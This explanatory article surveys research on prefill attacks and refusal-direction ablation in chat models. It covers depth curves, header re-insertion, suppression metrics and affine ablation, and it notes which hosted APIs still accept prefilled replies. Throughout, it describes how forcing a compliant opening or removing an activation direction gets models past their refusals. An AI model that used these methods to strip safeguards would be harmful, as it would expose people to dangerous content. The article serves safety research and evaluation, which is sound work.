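# Prefill attacks and activation ablation as tests of refusal in chat models

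## What do the two tests change in a chat model, and what would a committed refusal be?

A chat model is a language model trained to answer messages and to refuse requests its developer considers harmful. Researchers commonly use two interventions to test how robust these refusals are. *Prefilling* supplies the opening of the model's reply, for example "Sure, here is", and the model continues from there. *Ablation* removes one component from the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, and the model then writes the whole reply itself. Either intervention can stop a model from refusing, but they work very differently, and the results of both are easy to misinterpret without knowing how a model generates a reply.

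### How a chat model produces a reply

A language model takes a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. A sampling program picks one, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer sequence, so a reply of 300 tokens takes 300 rounds. Chat models work the same way. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide to the open-source Transformers library, stresses that all language models continue a sequence of tokens, with or without chat training.

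A *chat template* turns the list of messages into one long token sequence, with control tokens that mark whose turn it is. Two models fine-tuned from the same base model can use quite different control tokens. The template ends with the *assistant header*, the tokens between the user's message and the model's reply. In Llama 3.1, the header is a control token that closes the user's turn, then the word "assistant" between two more control tokens, then a blank line. Hugging Face warns that without a header, the model may continue the user's message instead of answering it.

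Pre-training on a huge body of text produces a *base model*, which continues text of any kind. Further training on example replies, and on ratings of the model's own replies, turns it into an *aligned model*. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) compared the two on 330 harmful instructions, with GPT-4 judging whether each answer was harmful. The base version of Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers 68.6% of the time, and the aligned version never did. The figures for Gemma-7B were 85.4% and 2.1%.

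Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its refusals with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and Gemma began 96.7% of its refusals with "I am unable". When Qi and colleagues made the base models, which had no safety training, start their replies with "I apologize, but I cannot", the share of harmful replies fell to 2.1% for Llama and 1.0% for Gemma. Text that starts as a refusal usually continues as one, and a base model has learned this from ordinary writing. Qi and colleagues argue that safety training relies on this shortcut and mainly changes the first few tokens of a reply, which they call shallow alignment.

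Ablation acts on the *residual stream*. For each token the model keeps a running vector, a few thousand numbers long in a mid-sized model. The vector starts as a representation of the token alone, and each layer reads it and adds something to it. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, write one layer's work on the token at position $i$ as

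$$\tilde{x}_i^{(l)} = x_i^{(l)} + \text{Attn}^{(l)}(x_{1:i}^{(l)}), \qquad x_i^{(l+1)} = \tilde{x}_i^{(l)} + \text{MLP}^{(l)}(\tilde{x}_i^{(l)}).$$

The attention step (Attn) brings in information from other positions. The MLP step applies a small neural network to the position's own vector. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into probabilities for the next token.

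The subscript $1{:}i$ means that attention at position $i$ covers only positions up to $i$. Hugging Face explains in its notes on caching that once the model has processed a token, later tokens never change that token's representation. Software can therefore store these intermediate results and reuse them for the rest of the reply.

### What each test touches

A *prefill* is text placed at the start of the model's own reply. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes it in its documentation as a final message in the assistant's role, from which the response continues immediately. Most uses are mundane. One of Hugging Face's examples opens the reply with the first characters of a JSON record, so that the model fills in the record and skips the pleasantries. A *prefill attack* uses the same mechanism with an opening that begins to comply with a request the model would refuse.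 (Engineers who run models use the word for something unrelated. In Oakland University's *KV-Cache*, a teaching page, "prefill" means processing the whole prompt in parallel before the first new token.)

A prefill cannot change anything the model has computed over the request, because later tokens do not affect earlier ones. Kwon (2026) built the study in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* around this fact, training a linear probe, a simple classifier applied to activations, to separate harmful from benign requests at the last token before the reply. Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, refused all 100 harmful requests without a prefill and 3 when its reply began with "Sure, here is". The probe's harmfulness score was 0.975 for the harmful requests the model answered after the prefill, 0.966 for those it refused without one, and 0.055 for benign requests.

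The harm signal has to survive the attack because, as Kwon notes, the activations over the prompt are "bit-for-bit identical" with and without the prefill. The match between 0.975 and 0.966 is therefore expected. The informative result is that the model had a strong harm signal to begin with and complied anyway.

A prefill changes everything from the forced words onwards, because the forced tokens have their own activations and each new token draws on those as well as on the request. The request can still pull the model towards refusal, and some evidence suggests that it does. Under a deliberately weakened prefill, the model refused 41 of 70 requests and complied with the other 29, and the harm probe predicted which ones it would refuse somewhat better than chance (an AUC of 0.63 to 0.72, where 0.5 is guessing). Kwon calls this moderate evidence, which seems fair for 70 prompts.

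Ablation changes the model's activations but leaves the text of the request and the template the same. Arditi and colleagues ran models on harmful and harmless instructions, averaged the activations for each group, and subtracted one average from the other to get a *refusal direction* in the residual stream. They then removed the component of each activation along that direction, at every layer and every token, as the model processed the prompt and generated its response. They also added the direction while the model handled harmless requests, to see whether it would refuse them, which is called activation addition. Unlike a prefill, ablation changes how the model processes the prompt itself.

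Ablation leaves the text unchanged only until the model writes its first token. If the ablated model opens with "Sure" where it would have opened with "I cannot", the rest of its answer continues from a compliant opening, much as it would after a prefill. The ablation result alone therefore doesn't show whether the later sentences of a long harmful answer also depend on the missing component or follow almost entirely from the first few words.

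### Refusal at depth k

The natural quantity for the prefill test is the chance that the model still refuses after someone has fixed the first $k$ tokens of its reply:

$$R(k) = P(\text{refuse} \mid \text{request, first } k \text{ reply tokens}).$$

The number $k$ is the *prefill depth*, and $R(0)$ is the ordinary refusal rate, with nothing forced. *Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell et al., 2025) calls this generation depth and counts from zero immediately after the prompt.

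$R(k)$ depends on which tokens are in the prefill as well as how many, so a curve of refusal against depth is hard to interpret without knowing where the prefill came from. Zhang and colleagues took their prefills from a model they had fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests, which gave them continuations thousands of tokens long. Kwon used a stock phrase and also tried six affirmative openings of different length and wording. Refusal fell from 100% to between 0% and 37% depending on the opening, mostly to 7% or less.

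$1 - R(k)$ is the share of replies that don't refuse, which can be larger than the share that are harmful, because a reply can fail to refuse and still be useless, evasive, garbled or harmless. Arditi and colleagues therefore give each reply two scores, a refusal score based on whether it contains stock phrases such as "I'm sorry", and a safety score based on whether a separate model judges its content harmful. The gap was small in Kwon's experiment, where a check of the content found that 94% of the non-refusals were coherent harmful text. If that share holds for the run above, 97 non-refusals in 100 would mean about 91 harmful answers. The gap could be far wider with a less capable model or an intervention that damages the model's fluency. Many papers instead report the *attack success rate*, which is the share of harmful requests that a judge (a human-written rule or a model) scores as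 answered harmfully under an attack.

### Two senses of "committed"

When people ask whether a model is committed to refusing, they may mean that the outcome is already predictable at some point if nobody interferes, or that the refusal survives interference.

An invented example shows how far apart these can be. Suppose a model gets a request it normally refuses. In 999 replies out of 1,000 it opens with "I can't" and goes on to refuse every time. In the remaining one it opens with "Sure, here is", and after that opening it refuses only 5% of the time. Its ordinary refusal rate is

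$$R(0) = 0.999 \times 1 + 0.001 \times 0.05 = 0.99905.$$

Before the first token, refusal is almost certain. Forcing the reply to begin with "Sure, here is" lowers the refusal rate to 0.05, even though the model, the request and the activations over that request are unchanged. $R(0)$ was still correct, because it averages the refusal rate over the openings the model might choose, weighted by how often it chooses them. An opening that occurs once in a thousand replies barely affects that average.

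A second model might open in exactly the same way but refuse 90% of the time after "Sure, here is", which makes its $R(0)$ 0.9999. The first model would fail to refuse about once in 1,000 ordinary replies and the second about once in 10,000, so a tester who only sends requests and reads answers would need thousands of samples to tell them apart. Forcing that phrase separates them at once. The best argument for prefilling as a test is that it measures behaviour in a situation the model almost never gets into by itself.

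The distinction also explains how two apparently conflicting claims in the literature can both be right. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) write in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* that a chat model without a reasoning stage must decide whether to refuse before its first reply token. Kwon concludes that the model computes refusal at the reply. Without interference, the probabilities at the assistant header largely determine whether the model refuses, so it is committed in the predictable sense. But those probabilities don't determine what the model writes after someone else has chosen the opening.

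Predictability also doesn't establish when a model settles on refusing. Yamaguchi and colleagues studied models that write out their reasoning before answering, and measured predictability by sampling many continuations from the same point. They note that a model could decide late in its reasoning and still reach the same decision every time, which would make the outcome predictable from the prompt.

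Survival as a criterion has a different weakness, which is that it depends on the intervention. A refusal might withstand four forced tokens but give way after a hundred, or withstand any prefill but disappear under ablation. The claim that a refusal is committed in this sense is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the intervention.

### Who runs the tests, and what access they need

Interpretability researchers such as Kwon and Arditi's group use the interventions to study how refusal arises inside the model. Developers of defences use them to measure how well their methods work. Zhang and colleagues first show that a 25-token harmful prefill cuts the refusal rate on AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests, from about 100% to below 10%, and then measure how much of that loss their method recovers. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) treats better resistance to prefills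 as a sign that a new training method affects more than the opening tokens.

Ablation is also useful to evaluators, because a model that refuses a test question may well know the answer. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) studied WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge, and removed the refusal direction as a check. This hardly changed the probability of the correct letter on multiple-choice questions, but it reduced signs of refusal on open-ended versions of often-refused questions. We would expect this result if the direction is related to refusal and has little to do with knowledge.

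The two tests need different access. A prefill test requires only control over the start of the reply and the ability to read what follows. Anyone who runs an open-weight model, one whose parameters are public, has both. So do users of a hosted service that accepts a partial reply, as DeepSeek's *Chat Prefix Completion (Beta)* does; its sample code forces the reply to open as a block of Python. Other services have stopped accepting prefills. Zhang and colleagues could still include Claude Sonnet 4 in their prefill tests in 2025, but according to Anthropic's *Claude API errors*, Claude 4.6 and later models and Claude Mythos Preview reject a prefilled reply with an error. This stops outsiders from mounting the attack or measuring $R(k)$ through that interface. The error is not evidence of how the models would behave if the interface allowed a prefill.

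Ablation requires more access than prefilling because the experimenter has to read and change activations while the model runs. In practice, the experimenter needs open weights or internal access at the company that built the model. Arditi and colleagues worked with 13 open models of up to 72 billion parameters. Kwon's main experiments used four models of 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters, small enough to run on an ordinary processor.

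## How far into a reply does a refusal hold when its opening is forced?

A single prefill shows whether one particular opening breaks a refusal. Researchers learn more by forcing openings of many lengths and plotting $R(k)$, the chance of refusal after $k$ forced tokens, against $k$. This depth curve shows how far into a harmful answer a model can still refuse. Qi and colleagues first ran the test in this form in 2024, on the chat versions of Llama-2 and Gemma.

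### Building a depth curve

The test needs a set of harmful requests and, for each one, a full harmful answer from which to take the forced tokens. The tester then works through four steps:

1. Put the first $k$ tokens of the reference answer at the start of the model's reply.
2. Let the model continue freely.
3. Have a judge label the continuation.
4. Repeat for other values of $k$, and plot the share of refusals (or of harmful answers) against $k$.

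Every depth uses the same reference answer, so a 40-token prefill consists of the 10-token prefill plus the next 30 tokens.

Qi and colleagues forced Llama-2-7B-Chat to begin its replies with the opening tokens of harmful answers from a jailbroken GPT-3.5 Turbo, which had answered all 330 of their harmful instructions. Without a prefill, Llama-2-7B-Chat gave no harmful answers to these instructions. The rate of harmful answers rose to 42.1% with 5 forced tokens, 51.5% with 10, 56.1% with 20 and 57.0% with 40. The first 5 tokens accounted for almost three quarters of the total rise, and doubling the prefill from 20 to 40 tokens added less than one percentage point.

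This curve plots harmful answers, so it rises where $R(k)$ falls. The rise doesn't exactly match the fall, because the 43% of attacks that failed at 40 tokens include harmless continuations as well as refusals.

### What safety training changes along the reply

Prefilling can also produce refusals. Qi and colleagues made base models about as safe as aligned ones by forcing their replies to open with "I apologize, but I cannot".

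How often the base models gave harmful answers depended on the exact words of the forced opening. The rate was at most 2.1% after "I apologize, but I cannot" and about 14% after "I apologize" alone. After "I am unable", it was 8.1% for Llama and 3.9% for Gemma. A plausible reason is that many kinds of text can follow an apology, while little except a refusal can follow "but I cannot".

These results show that safety training *could* work by changing only the opening. To find out whether it does, Qi and colleagues compared the aligned and base models token by token, using the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*. For two probability distributions $P$ and $Q$ over the next token $v$, it is

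$$D_{\text{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_v P(v) \log \frac{P(v)}{Q(v)}.$$

The divergence is zero if the two models give every token the same probability, and it grows the more their probabilities differ. In an invented example with only two possible tokens, if the aligned model gives "I" a probability of 0.98 at the start of a reply and the base model gives it 0.10, the divergence is about 2.16. If twenty tokens later the aligned model gives one token a probability of 0.60 and the base model gives it 0.55, their predictions are nearly the same, and the divergence is about 0.005.

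Qi and colleagues fed both models the same harmful answers and computed this divergence at each position, with $P$ from the aligned model and $Q$ from the base model. For both Llama and Gemma, it was much higher over the first few tokens than later. So once a harmful answer is under way, the aligned model predicts the next token much as the base model would.

Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, found the same decline in a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B. The divergence fell from about 1.8 at early positions to about 0.5 at late ones, and a four-token prefill succeeded 47.5% of the time.

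A divergence of 0.5 is well above zero, so this model's training did have some effect on later tokens. But KL divergence counts every difference between two models, including style. When Bach and colleagues listed the tokens that the base model favoured more than the aligned one, they mostly found punctuation, formatting and common words. Some of the late divergence may therefore be unrelated to safety.

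### Why training stops at the opening

Qi and colleagues attribute the pattern to what the model encounters during training. In one stage, the model imitates example replies, and people who write example refusals refuse from the first word. Hardly anyone would write half a harmful answer and then decline. In the next stage, the model writes its own replies, and training rewards the good ones. A model that has already learned to open with a refusal almost never produces a compliant opening, so training almost never penalizes what would follow one.

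They put the point as a product. If $h$ is a harmful answer to request $x$ and $h_1$ is its first token, then

$$\pi(h \mid x) = \pi(h_1 \mid x) \times \pi(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1).$$

Training can reduce the probability of a complete answer to nearly zero just by making the model less likely to start one. In the extreme case, the model never starts the answer but would certainly finish it if someone else wrote the opening. Neither the training reward nor an ordinary safety test would measure how likely the model is to finish an answer once it has been started.

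Bach and colleagues offer a different explanation, based on the training objective. They argue that early tokens receive a stronger training signal because they influence every later prediction, while a late token affects little beyond its own term in the loss. On this view, safety training is aimed at the whole reply, but its effect weakens as the reply goes on.

Their main evidence is an intervention during generation. At each step, they lowered the scores of tokens that the base model preferred more strongly than the aligned model did. This reduced the success rate of the four-token prefill from 47.5% to 0.2%, with little change on most general benchmarks. The result is good evidence that leftover base-model preferences help the attack succeed. It doesn't show why those preferences remained, since they would be there on either account.

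The explanation from missing data looks stronger. Qi and colleagues raised the divergence at later positions by fine-tuning on just 256 examples that switch from a harmful answer to a refusal, mixed with ordinary instructions. Training can evidently change later positions when the data includes refusals there. The two explanations are compatible, though, and a weaker signal at late positions might still affect how much data the training needs.

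### Prefills of up to 2,500 tokens

Forty tokens is about two sentences. Zhang and colleagues extended the test to 2,500 tokens, using reference answers that averaged more than 3,500 tokens, and had the model continue writing from each depth. They scored refusals crudely, by looking for stock refusal phrases in the next 50 tokens. They tested chat models from several families, including OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss, on requests from four benchmarks.

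As the 25-token result on AdvBench suggests, most chat models stopped refusing almost at once. Claude Sonnet 4 resisted prefills better than most but still refused less than 25% of AdvBench requests after a 100-token prefill. As the prefills grew towards 2,500 tokens, its refusal rate fell to between 0% and 15% across the four benchmarks.

Zhang and colleagues also tested models trained with Qi and colleagues' method to refuse in the middle of a reply. The training examples place the refusal somewhere within the first 100 tokens of a harmful answer. With this training, Gemma-2-9B refused about 90% of the time at a depth of 100 tokens and between 47% and 61% of the time at a depth of 500, depending on the benchmark.

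Zhang and colleagues conclude that such training only moves the point of failure deeper and sets up an arms race between the depth of training and the depth of attack. The results also support a milder reading. At five hundred tokens, five times the depth covered in training, the model still refused about half the time, while the same model without the extra training refused about 0% of the time. The trained model must have learned something more general than "refuse within the first hundred tokens".

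However, 50 steps of further fine-tuning on harmless instructions undid most of this learning, cutting refusal at depth 100 from 90% to 10%. Zhang and colleagues attribute the drop to a conflict between two training goals, because ordinary instruction training rewards smooth continuation and refusing mid-reply requires an abrupt break.

### Does the model lose track of the harm?

Zhang and colleagues tested a way of restoring refusals, and their results are strong evidence against the idea that the curve falls because the model recognises a harmful request at first and then loses track of it as the compliant text accumulates.

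After the harmful prefill, the researchers inserted a second assistant header, which contains no information about the request. The model then wrote up to 20 tokens from that position. The table gives refusal rates for Gemma-2-9B after 500 forced tokens.

| Condition | AdvBench | JailbreakBench | HEx-PHI | StrongREJECT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat model | 0.4% | 0.0% | 1.3% | 0.0% |
| Trained to refuse mid-reply | 58.1% | 56.0% | 47.0% | 61.3% |
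| Ordinary chat model, header inserted again | 90.8% | 85.0% | 79.2% | 93.6% |

The first and third rows have the same request, forced text and model parameters. Information the model could use to recognise harm must still have been available after 500 tokens of compliance, because a few generic template tokens were enough to restore refusal. The model didn't act on that information while it was in the middle of a sentence.

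The shallow-alignment account predicts that inserting an assistant header partway through a reply makes a refusal more likely. Safety training teaches the model to refuse right after that header, because that is where refusals occur in the training data. They almost never occur in the middle of a numbered list. Inserting the header there recreates the position in which the model learned to refuse.

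Alternatively, a header in an odd place might make the model refuse whatever comes before it. Zhang and colleagues tested this by inserting headers into harmless replies. Gemma-2-9B then refused at most 0.6% of the time on seven standard benchmarks of mathematics, coding and general knowledge. This is a fairly easy test because the questions are very different from harmful requests. On XSTest, whose harmless questions contain alarming words, the header triggered refusals 6.2% of the time.

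Zhang and colleagues could not edit Claude Sonnet 4's template directly, so they approximated the header by adding an extra assistant message containing only the word "assistant". The refusal rate returned to at least 90% at every depth they tested.

The header experiment doesn't establish where the information about harm comes from. By depth 500, the context contains both the request and a long, explicitly harmful passage. A model at a fresh header can detect the harm from that passage without having carried any assessment forward from the start. This is consistent with the measurements, in which activations at the inserted header separated harmful from harmless conversations better as depth increased. The experiment therefore shows that evidence of harm remains usable deep in a reply, but not that the model was tracking the harm all along.

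How often refusal returns also depends on the model's original training. Models that were easier to jailbreak, such as a version of Qwen distilled from DeepSeek-R1, refused less often after the header. A linear probe on the header's activations still flagged close to 100% of harmful replies in these models. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that the models represent the harm without acting on it.

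The probe's success could come partly from recognising the style of a jailbroken GPT model, such as its habit of opening with a promise of an exhaustive guide. Zhang and colleagues trained the probe on harmful text from such a model and harmless text from two other collections, and the prefills in the depth test also came from a jailbroken GPT model. The restored refusals avoid this problem because nobody trained anything to produce them.

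Yang, Zhao and Li (2026), in *J-Anchor*, tracked the model's internal signals at each token of the prefill. They used a Jacobian lens, an averaged linear map from a layer's activations to the model's output vocabulary. The lens measured how strongly the activations at each position pointed towards refusal words such as "sorry" and "cannot", or harm words such as "illegal" and "dangerous". They expressed both measurements relative to the average for harmless conversations.

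Both signals weakened as the prefill went on. By the end of it, the refusal signal had dropped to the level of a harmless conversation, while the harm signal was still above that level and stayed detectable as the model went on writing. In attacks that failed, the refusal signal recovered more strongly once the model was writing freely. Yang and colleagues call the pattern refusal-state erosion. They also found that putting the lost refusal component back reduces the success of both short and deep prefills, so the signal seems to matter for behaviour. (Kwon provides further causal evidence from the early part of the reply.)

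This fits the header experiment, although the two studies seem to differ on ordinary reply tokens. Zhang and colleagues found that activations at the last ordinary token of the reply were a poor guide to whether a conversation was harmful, and that a clear signal appeared only at an inserted header. Yang and colleagues found a harm signal at ordinary reply tokens. Both findings can be right, because the average signal can be higher for harmful conversations than for harmless ones even when individual conversations overlap a great deal. The harm signal in the middle of a reply is probably real but weak.

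### Suppression token by token

A depth test needs a new set of continuations for every value of $k$. A cheaper approach is to take a fixed harmful answer and compute how much safety training has lowered the probability of each of its tokens. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* defines the suppression at position $t$ as

$$\delta(t) = \log \frac{p_{\text{before}}(t)}{p_{\text{after}}(t)}.$$

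Here $p_{\text{before}}(t)$ and $p_{\text{after}}(t)$ are the probabilities the model gives the answer's token at position $t$ before and after safety training, given the request and the answer so far. A positive $\delta(t)$ means training has made the harmful token less likely. KL divergence averages this kind of log ratio over all possible next tokens, whereas $\delta(t)$ uses only the token in the harmful answer, so it measures resistance to that answer more directly.

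The study compared two ways of training on pairs of a safe and an unsafe reply. The standard method, direct preference optimization, uses the pairs in random order. The curriculum method goes from easy pairs to hard ones and periodically updates the reference model used to measure progress. All the models began as versions of Llama, Qwen and Yi with their refusals already removed, so any suppression came from the new training.

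Averaged over 200 unsafe replies and three models, suppression between positions 20 and 100 was 3.3 with standard training and 9.0 with the curriculum. If these are natural logarithms, a typical harmful token became about 27 times less likely under standard training and about 8,000 times less likely under the curriculum. The success rate of prefill attacks also fell, as one would hope:

| Model | No safety training | Standard training | Curriculum |
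|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B | 88.2% | 41.6% | 29.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 88.8% | 60.0% | 23.5% |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 82.0% | 34.2% | 15.3% |

The direction of the change is encouraging, but its size doesn't match the attack results. If an 8,000-fold reduction at every token amounted to refusal, a prefill would never work, yet it still worked 15% to 29% of the time. This is probably because the model can still write a different harmful answer when one is suppressed. Probability taken from a particular word can go to a refusal, but it can just as well go to a synonym or to a different way of organising the same instructions. The 200 replies also came from the same dataset as the training pairs, and training had explicitly made replies of that kind less likely.

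With standard training, suppression deep in the reply was 3.3, well above zero, but prefill attacks on those models still succeeded between 34% and 60% of the time. Per-token suppression is useful for comparing two training methods on the same model, but it can't replace having the model generate replies and reading them.

### A written decision before the reply

If a refusal is fragile because it depends on a few opening words, one remedy is to have the model state its decision before it replies. In *ShallowDefend*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) built such a defence for long conversations. The model first writes a short assessment of what the user wants, then a label such as COMPLY or REFUSE, and then the reply. They used reinforcement learning to train Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B to use the format well, and compared them with the same models given only instructions to follow it.

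Their depth test uses 104 conversations that end in a harmful request, and forces each reply to begin with the label REFUSE followed by the first $k$ tokens of a harmful reply. At $k = 0$ only the refusal is forced, as in the refusal-opening test, but with the label in place of "I apologize, but I cannot". In this case, even the models without the extra training gave a safe reply every time.

A handful of harmful tokens after the label then removed most of that safety in the untrained models, and safety stayed about level as more were added. The models continued the harmful text even though their own reply contained an explicit decision to refuse a few words earlier. That makes it hard to argue that prefill attacks work only because the model has no chance to commit to refusing.

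Training changed this for Llama, which stayed mostly safe after short prefills and whose curve declined gradually. The trained Qwen3 gained very little, and at larger depths its curve met that of the untrained version. The same recipe made refusals hold to quite different depths in two models of similar size, which is a reason not to generalise from a single model family. Ma and colleagues do not intend their defence to stop an attacker who can write into the assistant's reply, and all their curves eventually fall.

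They also forced the opposite label, COMPLY. The untrained models' safety collapsed, while the trained models remained far safer. So training had changed how the models reply as well as which label they pick.

Ma and colleagues measured the KL divergence between the trained and untrained models along an ordinary reply that the original model had written without the new format. The divergence was spread over the assessment, peaked around the place where the label normally comes, and then faded. This doesn't show that training has no effect after the decision, because two models can agree closely on one text and diverge on another. When tested on different text, the trained Llama clearly resisted harmful tokens in the region where the divergence had faded.

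### Reading the shape of a curve

A steep early drop in the curve, as in Llama-2 or the untrained ShallowDefend models, is good evidence that a refusal depends heavily on the opening words. A gradual decline, as in Gemma after mid-reply training, shows that the model can still refuse when it is well into a harmful answer. The test is most reliable for comparing two models on the same requests, with the same reference answers and judge. Several other conclusions require evidence beyond the curve.

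The same average refusal rate can come from very different behaviour on individual requests. Suppose a model refuses 50% of the time at a depth of 100. It might refuse half of the requests every time and the other half never, or it might refuse each request half of the time. In the first case, half of the refusals are committed, meaning that they survive this intervention. In the second, none reliably survives it. Sampling many continuations for each request would distinguish the two cases.

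The horizontal axis, prefill depth, also combines several variables. A deeper prefill is longer, contains more harmful detail, and leaves less of the answer to write. Reference answers also differ in where they agree to help. The jailbroken model that wrote Zhang and colleagues' prefills tended to begin with a long sentence promising a detailed guide, which put an explicit agreement in the first 25 tokens. An answer that started with a plain heading might produce a gentler curve on the same model. A tester could separate length from content by comparing a harmful prefill with a neutral passage of equal length.

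Curves from different studies also shouldn't be compared directly. At 40 tokens, 43% of the attacks on Llama-2 in Qi and colleagues' test failed to produce a harmful answer, whereas Zhang and colleagues report refusal rates below 10% at 25 tokens. Qi and colleagues count every answer that GPT-4 didn't judge harmful, while Zhang and colleagues count stock refusal phrases in a 50-token window, which would miss a later refusal. The studies also used different models and prefills, so we can conclude very little from the gap.

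A curve near zero has at least two explanations. The model may no longer have usable evidence of harm, or it may have the evidence and continue regardless. The header experiment separated these by changing the position the model wrote from while keeping the harmful text in place. The second explanation fits much better for most well-aligned models in that study.

Nearly all of these curves come from models released between 2023 and 2025, and the studies published in 2026 mostly reuse those models. Yang and colleagues included two newer small models, Qwen3.5-4B and Gemma 4 E4B, but they traced the internal signal token by token, not the refusal rate. There is even less evidence for the largest commercial models. The main example is Claude Sonnet 4, and outside researchers can't repeat the measurement on its successors because Anthropic's newer models reject prefilled replies.

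## What does removing a refusal direction show?

The inserted-header experiments suggest that a model can have usable evidence of harm without acting on it. Researchers use ablation to look for the part of a model's activations that refusal does depend on. In each of 13 chat models, Arditi and colleagues found a direction in the activations whose removal largely stopped the model from refusing harmful requests. Adding the direction made the model refuse harmless ones. This is a causal test because the researchers changed the activations themselves and observed the effect on the replies.

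### Finding the direction

Arditi and colleagues took 128 harmful instructions from public test sets and 128 harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions. They recorded the model's activations at every layer and every token of the assistant header. If $\mu_i^{(l)}$ is the average for harmful instructions at header position $i$ and layer $l$, and $\nu_i^{(l)}$ is the average for harmless ones, the *difference in means* is

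$$r_i^{(l)} = \mu_i^{(l)} - \nu_i^{(l)}.$$

Subtracting one average from the other cancels most of what the two groups share, such as the template and the English language. The result should include whatever drives refusal, but it could also include other average differences between the groups, such as topic or phrasing.

Each combination of layer and position gives one candidate, so Llama 3 8B, with 32 layers and five header tokens, has 160. Arditi and colleagues tried out the candidates on a further 32 harmful and 32 harmless instructions. To save time they didn't generate full replies. They used the log-odds that the first token would be one that typically opens a refusal, such as "I" in Llama 3. They then picked the candidate whose ablation gave the lowest score on harmful instructions, subject to three conditions:

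- Adding the candidate had to push the average log-odds of a refusal on harmless instructions above zero.
- Ablating it had to leave the model's next-token predictions on harmless instructions almost unchanged (a KL divergence below 0.1).
- It had to come from the first 80% of the model's layers.

The last condition rules out a trivial solution. A direction close to the output can represent the word "I" itself, and removing it would only stop the model from writing the usual words of a refusal. Arditi and colleagues also checked this by asking the ablated Llama 3 8B to repeat a standard refusal sentence, and it did.

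A tester has to repeat the search for every model, because the layer and token position of the chosen direction vary. In Llama-2 70B the direction came from about a quarter of the way through the layers, and in Qwen 72B from more than three quarters. Nine of the 13 directions came from the last header token, but in both Llama 3 models the best one came from the first header token, which closes the user's turn. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) followed a similar procedure on newer models and selected the last position in Gemma 2 2B, the fourth from last in Llama 3.2 3B and the eighth from last in Qwen 3 8B.

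### Removing the component

Dividing the chosen vector by its length gives a direction $\hat{r}$ of length 1. Directional ablation replaces each activation $x$ with

$$x' = x - \hat{r}(\hat{r} \cdot x).$$

The product $\hat{r} \cdot x$ is a single number, the component of $x$ along $\hat{r}$. In two dimensions, take $\hat{r} = (0.6, 0.8)$ and $x = (5, 10)$. The component is $0.6 \times 5 + 0.8 \times 10 = 11$, and

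$$x' = (5, 10) - 11 \times (0.6, 0.8) = (-1.6, 1.2).$$

The new vector's component along $\hat{r}$ is $0.6 \times (-1.6) + 0.8 \times 1.2 = 0$, and the part at right angles to $\hat{r}$ is unchanged. In a real model the vector has thousands of dimensions, and ablation changes it along only one direction.

Arditi and colleagues applied this after both the attention step and the MLP step of every layer. If they had applied it at one layer only, later layers could have written the component back. (An equivalent edit to the model's weights has the same effect.)

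In the converse test, activation addition, the researchers added the vector $r$ at full length to every token, but only at the layer $r$ came from.

### Is zero the right target?

Ablation sets the component along the refusal direction to zero for every request. Zero would be a natural target if harmless requests had a component of about zero, but the difference in means doesn't guarantee this, because it gives only the distance between the two groups and not where either group lies.

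Suppose that harmless requests in the example have an average component of 4. Ablation then takes the activation past the harmless level to a value that may be unusual for any request. To make the activation look harmless along this direction, we should restore the 4:

$$(-1.6, 1.2) + 4 \times (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, 4.4).$$

Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024) raised this objection in *Refusal in LLMs Is an Affine Function*. An affine function is a linear function plus a constant, and the constant here is the harmless average. Their method removes the component, restores the harmless average, and adds a chosen multiple $\alpha$ of the difference in means. Setting $\alpha = 0$ should make the model treat any request as harmless, and setting $\alpha = 1$ should make it refuse any request.

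If harmful requests average 11 in the example and harmless ones average 4, the difference in means has length 7. Three ways of suppressing refusal would then change the components as follows:

| Intervention | Harmful request | Harmless request |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 4 |
| Ablation | 0 | 0 |
| Ablation, with the harmless average restored | 4 | 4 |
| Subtracting the difference in means | 4 | −3 |

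Subtracting the refusal vector moves a harmful request's activation along the refusal direction to the normal level for harmless requests, but it pushes a harmless request's activation well below that level. Arditi and colleagues found that subtraction suppressed refusal about as well as ablation but made Gemma 7B much worse at predicting its own earlier replies to harmless instructions. The loss, which measures prediction error, rose from 0.20 to 0.66 under subtraction and only to 0.23 under ablation.

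The small increase under ablation suggests that the component along the chosen direction was close to zero on harmless requests. The selection rule probably helped, because ablating a candidate with a large component on those requests would tend to disturb the model's predictions, and the KL condition would then exclude it.

Marshall and colleagues steered ten open models with the affine method and reported more consistent control than with activation addition alone. Ablation made one model, Hermes Eagle, produce digits and fragments of words, while the affine method gave coherent text. Hermes Eagle is a recurrent network, which carries a running state from token to token instead of attending to all earlier tokens. Because this result comes from a single model with an unusual architecture, it is weak evidence about ordinary chat models.

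The affine method wasn't exact either. For Llama 3 8B, it controlled refusal best at $\alpha = -0.5$ and $\alpha = 1.5$, which are beyond the averages that should have been enough. Marshall and colleagues suggest that the direction may be flawed or that ablation may not fully erase the information.

In *Centered Ablation*, Dang and Ngo (2026) provide better evidence that the zero point matters in transformers, but only for ablation after the last layer, where they could calculate its effect on the next token exactly. In Llama-3.2-3B, the average cosine between the activations and the refusal direction was 0.32 for harmful requests and −0.28 for harmless ones, so ablation altered harmless text almost as strongly as harmful text. After ablation, 86% of replies to harmful requests still opened with a refusal. On Gemma-2-9B, the same procedure made half of the replies collapse into repetition.

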